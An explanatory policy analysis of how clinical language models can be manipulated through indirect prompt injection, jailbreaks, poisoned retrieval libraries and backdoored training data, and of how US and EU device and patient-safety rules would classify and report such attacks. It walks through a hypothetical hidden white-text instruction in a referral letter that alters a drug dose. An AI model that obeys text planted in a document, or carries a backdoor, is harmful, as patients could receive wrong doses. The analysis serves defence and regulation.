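# Treating adversarial manipulation of clinical language models as a patient safety hazard

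## How clinical language models can be manipulated, and what counts as a hazard

A clinical language model is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, used in health care to summarise records, draft notes, advise clinicians or talk to patients. Someone who controls part of the text it processes, or part of its training data, may be able to manipulate it into dropping an allergy from a summary, stating the wrong dose or recommending a drug that the patient must not take. Computer security specialists, medical device regulators and hospital safety teams all deal with failures of roughly this kind, but they use different terms and follow different rules.

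### What the models do in 2026

Most US hospitals now use generative AI, software that writes new text rather than scoring or sorting data. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 77% used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was note-taking, with 73% of hospitals having software that turns the recording of a consultation into a clinical note. About a third used generative AI for discharge summaries, and similar shares used it for chart summaries at nursing handoff and for patient chatbots. The survey closed in October 2025, and use was growing so fast that these figures are probably too low by now.

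Clinicians also seek advice from AI on their own initiative. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. Clinicians often asked about topics outside their specialty, where they are presumably less likely to spot a wrong answer.

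Vendors are connecting language models directly to electronic health records. Bruce (2026), in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*, reports how hospital executives reacted to a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, the market-leading record system in the United States. Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*, describes a product that searches the chart by voice, summarises a hospital stay and enters bedside observations. Oracle calls it an agent, the usual term for software in which a model takes actions as well as writing text.

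Agents are less common than note-takers so far. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, which found agents in production at 28% of organisations and in trial at another 44%. Imprivata, a digital security company, sponsored the survey, so the numbers are best read as rough. A manipulated agent with broad access might alter a doctor's order by itself, whereas a misleading summary needs a person to act on it. In one US pilot, a model already renews prescriptions.

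### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Most software keeps commands and data apart, and databases are the standard example because they once failed to. In the 1990s, security researchers described how an attacker could type database commands into an ordinary web form and have the database run them, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers eventually fixed this with queries that pass the visitor's text to the database separately, as data it never executes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for language models.

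When a nurse asks a model for a summary, the software around the model joins the vendor's instructions, the nurse's request, and the notes, laboratory results and letters from the chart into one stream of text, called a prompt. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. This calculation has no built-in way to separate the vendor's sentences, which are instructions, from the letter's sentences, which are information to summarize. Because developers train models to follow instructions, a model may also follow a sentence in a letter that is worded as an instruction.

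To defend against prompt injection, developers train models to give priority to the operator's text, wrap outside documents in markers, and filter for suspicious phrases. In David C's view, these measures make an attack harder but don't create a boundary, and an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever solve prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers solved SQL injection.

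An attack may take very little, as a hypothetical case shows. A clinic refers a patient to a hospital with a PDF letter. A line of white type on the white page instructs any model that processes the file to report a different dose of one of the patient's drugs. A doctor who opens the file sees an ordinary letter. The hospital's summariser works from the extracted text, which doesn't preserve the colour of the type, and its summary gives the wrong dose with nothing to set it apart from the rest. David C's own example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV to get past a recruiter's screening model.

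### Types of attack

The hidden line in the letter is an indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that a model takes as instructions although its operator meant it as data. It is indirect if it arrives in a document, record or web page, and direct if the user types it. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts meant to get a model past its own safety limits. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in a model's training data. An attacker can also plant such material in a library that the model searches.

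| Attack | Who acts | Where it enters | When | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The chat or search box | During use | The conversation log, if the operator keeps one |
| Jailbreak | The user | The chat box | During use, sometimes over many turns | The conversation log, if the operator keeps one |
| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can get a document, message or web page in front of the model | The record, the inbox or the web | Possibly long before anyone asks the model a question | The original document, and the full prompt if the operator logs it |
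| Poisoned retrieval library | Anyone who can add to the library or edit it | The library | Before the search that finds the planted entry | The entry itself, until someone changes or deletes it |
| Poisoned training data or model | Someone upstream, such as a data supplier, a web author or a distributor of altered models | The training data or the model's internal parameters | Before the hospital installs the model | Little that the hospital can see |

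Direct injections and jailbreaks both come from the user, but they have different targets. A direct injection overrides the operator's instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who gets a poorly secured hospital tool to list every patient with a particular diagnosis. A jailbreak bypasses the limits the developer trained into the model, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous medical advice as fiction or teaching material. A user who attempts to jailbreak a patient chatbot will often be the person most at risk from it.

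In indirect injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, so a clinician who asks for a summary has done nothing unusual and has no reason for suspicion. Goh and colleagues mention imported clinical notes and outside documents as routes for injected text, and they cite an experiment in which instructions embedded in text and images made models worse at detecting malignant lesions. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, add middleware and plug-ins, the software that connects a user to a model, which can insert text that the user never sees.

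Many tools search a library of guidelines, drug references or earlier notes and paste the passages they find into the prompt. A passage planted in that library can carry a hidden instruction, making it an indirect injection that can keep working for as long as the passage stays there. A planted passage can also simply be false. If a forged guideline gives the wrong maximum dose, a model that repeats it faithfully has done what its operator asked, and a filter that looks for stray instructions would miss the forgery because it contains none.

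An attacker can corrupt a model before it reaches a hospital. One way is to poison the training data with examples that tie a harmful output to a trigger phrase, so that the model behaves normally until the phrase appears. This hidden trigger is called a backdoor, and in one experiment that Goh and colleagues cite, 100 planted examples were enough to bias a model's output in this way. An attacker can also download an openly available model, alter its parameters directly and share it again. Models corrupted by either method can score as well as clean ones on standard tests, and later safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. The harmful output appears "with no obvious trace of upstream tampering", and hospital staff may mistake it for the result of an injection at their own site.

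However, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Its documented cases include Google's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down within a day in 2016. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A clinical model that its vendor trains once and then freezes gives an attacker fewer opportunities, although developers still train on more web text than experts could screen. Investigators can sometimes trace a poisoned output back to the training examples responsible, but they need the training data, which a hospital that bought its model will rarely have.

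Language models can make mistakes without an attacker. They hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in the record or in fact. Lee and colleagues ran 108 simulated consultations without injected text as a control for their attacks, and the models gave unsafe advice in 4 of them. They tested three small commercial models that are now outdated. On the screen, an unintended mistake can look the same as a recommendation planted by an attacker.

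A hospital can distinguish manipulation from hallucination only if it has kept the evidence behind the output. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. In the referral case, such a log would contain the hidden line. Without the log or the original PDF, the wrong dose looks like a hallucination, and staff will probably record it as one. That mistake could lead to further harm because an attacker can pick a patient, a drug or a hospital and repeat whatever worked, whereas hallucinations have no target.

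### Hazard, vulnerability and patient safety event

Device manufacturers take their vocabulary from ISO 14971, the risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), to give the standard its title, defines four terms that build on one another:

- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
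- A **hazard** is a "potential source of harm".
- A **hazardous situation** is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards.
- **Risk** combines the probability that harm will occur with the severity of that harm.

Information fits this scheme a little awkwardly, since a wrong number on a screen injures no one until somebody acts on it. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, treats wrong information as a link in a chain of causes. It notes that many companies use the word "hazard" only for the last link before the hazardous situation. It also finds it useful to define a hazard as any outward behaviour or failure of the device that contributes to harm. Under that definition, the false summary is the hazard, and the hidden line in the letter is an earlier cause. Manipulation is then one way for a hazard to arise, and the model can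 produce the same hazard without manipulation.

The standard covers deliberate acts as well as accidents. Its scope includes risks from data and systems security, and it states that the "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a device can be intentional. That phrase fits a patient who jailbreaks a triage chatbot better than it fits the author of the referral letter, who never uses the product. The letter could instead fall under a clause in ISO's companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, on hazardous situations that arise from security vulnerabilities. In June 2026, ISO published more specific guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, but it expressly excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026).

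Security specialists start from the vulnerability, a weakness that someone could use to make a system misbehave. An exploit is the use of that weakness. Exploitability is how easily someone could use it, which can be judged without a history of past attacks. This makes it more useful than probability for assessing attacks. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail by testing many valves, but no such test gives the chance that a stranger will send a doctored letter next month.

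Hospital safety teams define a patient safety event as an event in care that harmed a patient or could have. If the event did not reach the patient, for example because a pharmacist caught the wrong dose, it is a near miss. The definition does not specify cause or intent.

| Stage of the referral case | Device risk (ISO 14971) | Security | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser can take text in a letter as instructions, but no such letter has come | A foreseeable cause of a hazard | Vulnerability | No event yet |
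| A letter puts the wrong dose into the summary of a patient who is due the drug | Hazardous situation | Exploit | Near miss, if someone catches it in time |
| The patient takes the dose and falls ill | Harm | Consequence of the exploit | Event with harm |

The three columns differ in some cases. If the model had hallucinated the dose, the security column would have no exploit to record, but the other two would be the same from the second row down. A weakness that a researcher demonstrates in a laboratory, with no patient involved, is already a vulnerability and belongs in a manufacturer's risk analysis, but a hospital's safety team has no event to report.

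Regulators and hospitals can classify the same wrong dose as a device hazard, an exploited vulnerability or a patient safety event. Their choice determines who is told, how quickly, and who must fix the cause.

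## The case for treating manipulation as a device security vulnerability

The main advantage of treating manipulation as a security vulnerability is that the rules can apply before anyone is hurt. A hospital that finds a weakness in its summariser before anyone has exploited it has no patient safety event to report. But if the summariser is a medical device, its manufacturer may already have legal duties to assess the weakness, tell customers and reduce the risk. The rules also make the manufacturer responsible for the repair. Hospital staff who find a hidden line in a referral letter can delete the letter, but only the manufacturer can change the product at every site that uses it.

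Both advantages depend on the tool being a medical device in law, and not every clinical language model is one.

### What US law requires of a cyber device

Congress added section 524B, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers anyone who applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a cyber device through any of five routes. The most common is the 510(k) notification, in which a manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A cyber device is a device that includes software the applicant validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

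The FDA reads this definition broadly. Under *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device counts as able to connect to the internet if it has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a link to a cloud server or even a USB port, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to go online. A language model that runs on a vendor's servers therefore qualifies. Its vulnerability to prompt injection seems to satisfy the last part of the definition.

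The applicant then has four duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities and exploits after the product goes on sale. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, an agreed way for outside researchers to report a flaw and for the company to make it public.
- It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and it must make patches available.
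- It must supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.
- It must meet any further requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

The manufacturer must release patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle that it can justify. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, the manufacturer must release a patch as soon as possible, outside that cycle. Both duties apply even if no attack has taken place.

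The FDA takes "related systems" to include update servers, connections to hospital networks and other software under the manufacturer's control. This would plausibly cover a drug library that the manufacturer runs and that its language model searches before answering. The manufacturer would then have to protect the library against planted entries, as well as protecting the model.

The bill of materials is less useful here. If researchers found a backdoor in an openly available model, hospitals and manufacturers could search their lists for products built on it, but only if the lists included the model as a component. The statute mentions only software components, not training data, so even a complete list might not show that someone had poisoned the data.

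Unlike most guidance, Section 524B is legally binding. A manufacturer that neglects the required processes or patches commits a prohibited act, and the FDA can also keep a product off the market. In one example from its 2026 guidance, the FDA reviews nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer's data don't resolve the concern, the agency would probably refuse to find the product equivalent to its predecessor, even though the example involves no attack or injured patient.

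Because Congress tied these duties to applications, a product that reached the market before March 2023 is not subject to them until its manufacturer has to file again, for instance for a major modification. The FDA keeps its general authority over the safety of older devices, which can extend to their security.

### Why security risk doesn't depend on past frequency

The FDA issued its current premarket cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper, in *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the agency revised the text to match a new quality management rule, using its procedure for minor changes and clarifications. The recommendations are not binding, but they show manufacturers what reviewers expect.

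Reviewers expect a threat model, a structured account of what an attacker might do and what would stop them. The manufacturer maps the whole system, including suppliers, updates and connected products, and states its assumptions. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data that travels across it. For a summariser, the natural counterpart would be to assume that an adversary can write some of the text in the patient's chart. A manufacturer that made this assumption would have anticipated the referral letter before any hospital received one.

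The agency also asks for a "multi-patient harm view", an analysis of attacks that could affect many patients together. In its example, bedside monitors all restart at once, and there are too few staff to watch every patient. A poisoned passage in a shared drug library could also affect many patients, since any hospital that searched the library might retrieve it.

The manufacturer then has to judge how serious each risk is. ISO 14971 bases safety risk partly on the probability of harm, but the FDA considers that probability impossible to calculate for security incidents, either from historical data or by modelling. It recommends that manufacturers assess security risk separately, based on exploitability, and state how they will use the result in the safety assessment.

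The separation is justified because an attacker can deliberately trigger a defect that rarely occurs by chance. For example, an odd combination of words that causes a summariser to drop the allergy list might occur by chance in one letter out of a million. An engineer who looked only at frequency might reasonably leave the defect alone, but someone who knew the combination could put it in every letter they sent. The FDA similarly notes that a clinician may occasionally stumble on a software anomaly, whereas an attacker can look for it and trigger it continuously.

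A record without security incidents is therefore weak evidence that a device is secure. The FDA expects products to become easier to exploit over their lives, and if hired specialists break into a product during a penetration test, it treats that as a sign that others will later do the same. It recommends repeating security tests regularly after release, for example every year. It also wants manufacturers to track what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long customers took to install it.

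### The FDA's list of AI threats

The premarket guidance applies to devices with AI but contains little about attacks specific to them. The FDA addressed these attacks in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its cybersecurity section gives seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen. The right-hand column below adds hypothetical cases.

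| Threat in the draft | What the attacker does | How it might look in a clinical language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserts false or altered data | Forged notes in the training data pair a drug with the wrong dose |
| Model inversion or stealing | Works out details of the model, or copies it | A rival sends thousands of queries to reproduce a triage model |
| Model evasion | Crafts inputs that the model will misclassify | A reworded message gets an emergency marked as routine |
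| Data leakage | Gains access to sensitive training or live data | A prompt draws out another patient's notes |
| Overfitting | Ties the model too closely to particular data | A model tuned on narrow planted data fails on unfamiliar notes |
| Model bias | Skews the training data, exploits a known bias or plants a backdoor | A trigger phrase makes the model favour one company's drug |
| Performance drift | Shifts the data gradually so that accuracy falls | Small edits to a reference library accumulate over months |

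The FDA's list does not include prompt injection. The closest entry is model evasion, but the FDA describes evasion as a way to cause incorrect classifications, which fits software that labels scans better than software that writes summaries. Because the agency presents the seven entries as examples, the omission doesn't exempt manufacturers from addressing prompt injection, but it leaves them without specific advice on the attack that outsiders can most easily attempt.

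The suggested defences also lean towards older kinds of AI. To counter evasion, the FDA proposes adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. A program can check that a blood pressure reading is a number within a plausible range, but a referral letter has no comparable pattern. Nor can the program simply block sentences about doses, since the doctor may need to read them. The recommended tests are easier to apply to language models. The agency asks for penetration testing and for fuzz testing, in which testers feed a product large amounts of malformed input, and testers could include hidden instructions in both.

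The document still appears to be a draft in December 2026. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told a conference that the centre planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. An FDA agenda puts it on the "B-list" of guidance to finalise, which ranks below the A-list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is again among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

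In a discussion paper published on 18 August, the FDA (2026) sought advice on how to assess the risks of devices with generative AI and monitor them after sale. It received more than 500 comments, and commenters gave conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Manufacturers of clinical language models thus have a binding statute and general security guidance, but no settled rules specific to their technology.

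### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The main document for products already on sale is the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). Although it predates clinical language models by years, it contains the most practical part of the US scheme, a procedure for deciding how to respond to a newly found weakness and by when.

The manufacturer first rates how easily the vulnerability can be exploited. The FDA suggests using a scoring tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which considers whether an attacker can work remotely, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do anything. The manufacturer then rates the worst likely injury on a scale from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). It plots the two ratings against each other and decides whether the risk of patient harm is controlled (acceptable)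 or uncontrolled. The FDA wants manufacturers to choose one of these two categories even in borderline cases.

The hidden line in the referral letter would probably be rated an uncontrolled risk. The attacker can work from anywhere, needs no hospital account and only has to wait for someone to request a summary. A wrong dose of an anticoagulant can kill a patient. The attack is harder to score than a conventional exploit, though, because the same line may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

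If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can fix the weakness through a routine update and generally doesn't have to report the update under part 806 of the FDA's regulations, which covers corrections and removals of devices on the market. In one of the FDA's examples, a faulty database setting exposes patients' information without letting anyone alter it. The FDA considers this risk controlled because its definition of patient harm excludes loss of confidentiality. By the same reasoning, an injected prompt that leaked records would count as less urgent than one that changed a dose, although privacy law might treat the leak differently.

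If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer must reduce it as quickly as possible and normally has to report under part 806. The FDA offers an incentive for speed. It does not intend to enforce the part 806 requirement if the manufacturer meets all of these conditions:

1. Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event associated with the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability, the manufacturer tells its customers, describes the likely impact, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan to bring the risk down.
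3. Within 60 days of learning about it, the manufacturer validates a fix and distributes it, so that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. The manufacturer actively participates in an information sharing analysis organisation, a body through which companies warn each other about threats, and gives that body its notices to customers.

In one hypothetical case in the guidance, an implanted heart device has a password written permanently into its software, and a researcher shows that an unauthorised person could reprogram the device. The manufacturer knows of no attack and rates exploitability as moderate, but it classes the risk as uncontrolled because a patient could die. It notifies those affected and distributes an emergency patch within 60 days. It also has to report to the FDA because it doesn't belong to an information-sharing organisation.

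A manufacturer that leaves an uncontrolled risk in place may face FDA enforcement. The agency may consider the product to have a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death, even if nobody has been injured. No hospital incident system puts comparable pressure on a company over a weakness that only a researcher has demonstrated.

### The Abbott pacemaker recall

The FDA and a manufacturer have already acted on this reasoning. In August 2016, Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had shorted St. Jude Medical's stock, publicised security flaws that the research company MedSec had found in St. Jude's heart devices. Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017, and that August the FDA announced a recall covering about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Someone near a patient could have used commercially available equipment to send a pacemaker commands that drained its battery or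 changed its pacing. Neither Abbott nor the FDA knew of any patient harmed by an attack.

The recall required no surgery. Patients visited a clinic, where staff installed new firmware, the software stored inside the device, in about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working completely, or about 14 failures if all 465,000 patients accepted it.

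There were no known attacks to weigh against those 14 expected failures, so a comparison of the two numbers would have favoured leaving the pacemakers alone. The FDA and Abbott offered the update because the weakness was real and the potential injury severe, and they advised doctors to discuss the risks with each patient. The agency can therefore support action that carries risks of its own to address a vulnerability before anyone has been harmed. The comparison with language models is limited because Abbott could add a check that blocked unauthorised commands, whereas David C doubts that developers will ever find such a clean fix for prompt injection.

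### When a patient has been harmed

Once an exploit has contributed to an injury, the manufacturer also has duties under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, which covers medical device reports. It has 30 calendar days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

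Under part 803, hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that injured nobody. If a pharmacist catches the wrong dose from the doctored letter, the hospital can therefore leave it unreported, and the manufacturer may never learn of a problem it should assess.

An event caused by exploitation still falls within this system. In another example from the 2016 guidance, a device fails because someone has exploited an unknown flaw, and the failure may have contributed to a patient's death. The manufacturer reports the event under part 803 and its emergency patch under part 806. Under the FDA's scheme, then, one incident can be both an adverse event and a vulnerability, so an injury can still be counted when manipulation is classified as a security problem.

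### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also treats security as part of safety. Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, and to set minimum requirements for the networks and security measures that users need. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for repairing a vulnerability. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets short deadlines for reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but it exempts products covered by the device regulation.

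The EU's incident reporting rules are stricter than those in the United States. Under Article 87, manufacturers have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include malfunctions that might have led to death or serious deterioration, so a wrong dose that a pharmacist intercepted could qualify. Manufacturers must also report field safety corrective actions, which are steps to reduce the risk of a serious incident with a product already on the market. Abbott's firmware update would fit that description.

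The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction in a letter fits the last category much better than it fits the FDA's description of evasion, and the European text is binding law.

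Article 73 of the same act requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. For AI that is a medical device, though, the article covers only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Manufacturers report injuries under the device regulation instead, so that they don't have to report them twice.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk AI requirements for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They also postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk uses, which include triage of emergency patients, to 2 December 2027. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before then. Until the requirements take effect, a European hospital has to rely mainly on the device regulation.

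The deadlines start from different events:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's 2016 guidance, as a condition for skipping a part 806 report | The manufacturer learns of a vulnerability with uncontrolled risk | 30 days to notify customers, 60 to distribute a fix |
| Part 806 (US) | The manufacturer begins a reportable correction or removal | 10 working days |
| Part 803 (US), manufacturers | The manufacturer learns of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
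| Part 803 (US), hospitals | The hospital learns of a death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| Article 87, Medical Device Regulation (EU) | The manufacturer learns of a serious incident | 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on severity |

The 30 and 60 days are the only deadlines in the table that run from the discovery of a weakness.

### A flaw with no complete patch

Critics can object that those deadlines assume engineers can remove the flaw. A programmer can close an open port or delete a hard-coded password within 60 days. Prompt injection has no such fix, so a manufacturer might miss every deadline, or block only the wording that a researcher reported and declare the risk controlled.

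The FDA's 2026 guidance gives the objection some support. In a footnote, the FDA interprets the updates and patches required by section 524B as actions that modify the device's code. That interpretation suits conventional bugs but is hard to apply to a weakness in a model that the manufacturer may have licensed from another company and cannot retrain.

But the 2016 deadlines concern the risk to patients, not the flaw itself. The FDA defines remediation as any action that reduces an uncontrolled risk to an acceptable level. This includes compensating controls, safeguards outside the device's own design, which the agency accepts may sometimes serve as a long-term solution. It also acknowledges that nobody can secure medical devices completely. A manufacturer could therefore meet the 60-day condition without solving prompt injection.

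The manufacturer of the summariser in the referral case might stop it from processing letters from outside the hospital, or use ordinary software to take doses directly from the structured medication list so that no letter could alter them. Either measure would change the product's code, so it would also count as a patch under the narrower reading. The manufacturer could make either change in the software around the model, even if another company owned the model. The FDA expects manufacturers to manage the risks of components they didn't write and to plan for replacing them.

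This reply is persuasive, but customers often have to carry out the compensating controls themselves. In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect a device from the network while it prepares a patch. If a manufacturer responds to prompt injection by telling doctors to compare every summary with the original chart, the hospital does most of the work, and the promise that one party will fix the problem looks much weaker. The FDA accepts such transfers of risk only when the manufacturer has assessed the risk and explained it to users, and it wants evidence that users can do the task.

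It is also unclear when the 60 days begin. Developers have known about prompt injection in general since 2022, and 60 days counted from then would have ended before many of today's products existed. A more workable reading would start a new 60-day period whenever someone demonstrates a route to patient harm in a particular product. The manufacturer would then have to test rewordings of the attack as well as the original, since a fix that stops only one wording hardly makes the risk acceptable.

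For some products, no available control may reduce the risk enough. An agent that reads messages from strangers and changes prescriptions without review might lose its purpose if the manufacturer removed either ability. Under the rules, a manufacturer that cannot bring the risk to an acceptable level should not keep selling the product in that form. The manufacturer may not welcome this result, but it doesn't make the classification wrong.

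### Device reports miss many AI failures

The other serious objection is that the FDA may lack evidence of harm. Reports under part 803 go into its public database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). If few AI failures reach the database, the agency may believe a product is safe because nobody has recognised the harm it causes.

Two studies support that worry. David Lyell and colleagues found 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning (*More than algorithms*, 2023). Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, accounted for 82% of them. Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports on AI-enabled devices (*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, 2024). They judged that 108, about a quarter, might relate to the AI, and that another 148 contained too little information to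 tell.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. That averages little more than one report per device, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The low count may partly reflect safe products, but the database cannot show how much.

These studies mostly concern older AI, such as software that analyses images or measurements. Manipulation of a language model would probably be harder to detect, because a wrong dose planted by an attacker can look like a hallucination. Even a diligent hospital could report the wrong dose accurately without mentioning an attack.

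The gap in incident data weakens part 803 much more than the vulnerability rules. Manufacturers can learn about weaknesses from their own tests, outside researchers, software suppliers and sharing organisations, and the FDA expects them to monitor all of these. Muddy Waters and MedSec exposed the pacemaker flaws without any injury reports. If anything, poor incident data strengthens the argument for acting once someone has shown that a weakness can be exploited, because reports might take a very long time to accumulate in MAUDE.

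Security testing cannot fully replace the missing reports. A tester can show that a hidden line in a letter changes a dose in the summary, but not how often such lines appear in real letters, whether pharmacists catch the error, or how many patients take the wrong dose. Manufacturers could supply some of this information by following the FDA's recommendation to design devices that detect attacks and preserve evidence of them, but hospitals would still have to notice what happened to the patient.

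## The case for treating manipulation as a patient safety event

Hospital staff already file an incident report when a patient falls or receives the wrong drug, and a safety team decides whether to investigate. If hospitals classified manipulation as a patient safety event, a dose that an attacker changed would go into the same reporting system as a dose that a doctor mistyped.

Suppose the summary in the referral case gives twice a patient's correct dose of warfarin, an anticoagulant. The patient may bleed, and will need the same treatment whether someone hid an instruction in the letter, the model hallucinated or a doctor mistyped the dose. In each case, the hospital must also check whether other patients have wrong doses. If attacks were reported to one team and errors to another, staff would need to know the cause before they could report the incident, and they usually won't know it on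 the first day.

Clinicians are well placed to be the first to notice the effects of manipulation. A pharmacist who remembers the patient's usual dose may question the new one, and a nurse may see unexplained bruises. The manufacturer sees neither, and a hospital's security software treats a malicious PDF from a referring clinic like any other PDF. If the pharmacist stops the order, the hospital's safety team counts it as a near miss and wants it reported to them, but US device rules don't require the hospital to report it.

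The safety team also does not have to settle whether the tool is a medical device. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026 (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). These chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are not regulated as devices. ECRI deliberately tested only general-purpose products and left out health-specific ones such as OpenEvidence, according to *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, the Massachusetts patient safety agency.

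Patient safety systems already cover deliberate acts as well as accidents, so there is precedent for including attacks on clinical language models. In England, self-harm is the national safety priority that staff flag third most often, after pressure ulcers and falls, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). In the United States, the National Quality Forum's list of serious reportable events includes assaults on patients and care by someone impersonating a doctor.

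### How a US report becomes a national lesson

The pharmacist's report first goes into the hospital's incident system. If the hospital works with a patient safety organisation (PSO), it can forward the report to them. PSOs are federally listed bodies that collect reports from many providers and look for patterns. ECRI says the PSO it runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has gathered more than 8 million reports.

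Congress created PSOs in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 because hospitals feared that a frank account of an error would become evidence in a malpractice suit. The act gives legal privilege to "patient safety work product", which includes the reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for its PSO, so a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain them. The privilege doesn't extend to the medical record or other original documents, so anyone who could have demanded the referral letter before still can.

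Analysts can combine reports from different hospitals only if the reports describe events in the same terms. ONC's *Health IT PSO Analysis Final Report* (2014) explains that the act authorised the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the federal health department, to develop standard definitions and forms called Common Formats. PSOs can then de-identify reports and contribute them to a national database. The Florida Hospital Association's *Common Formats* says the aim is to pool comparable information to find new opportunities for improvement.

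Pooling incident reports could help detect manipulation. If two hospitals each record one wrong dose after a language model summarises a letter about a patient, neither has much reason to suspect the letter. A patient safety organisation (PSO) that received both reports might notice that the letters came from the same clinic, or that the hospitals used the same summariser.

The reporting chain has gaps, though. Hospitals choose whether to join a PSO and what to send it. Common Formats are active for hospitals, community pharmacies and nursing homes, according to a paper AHRQ filed in December 2025. That leaves out doctors' offices, many of which now use AI to write notes.

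### How a report travels in England

England's system is more centralised. Staff usually record an event in their own organisation's software, which sends the record to the national Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) service and resends it after each amendment. An algorithm, fixed rules and finally human data officers remove identifying details from the free text, as NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* describes. The national patient safety team reviews the records and can issue alerts to the whole health service. Recording is largely voluntary, except where it fulfils another legal duty, such as notifying the care regulator of a death.

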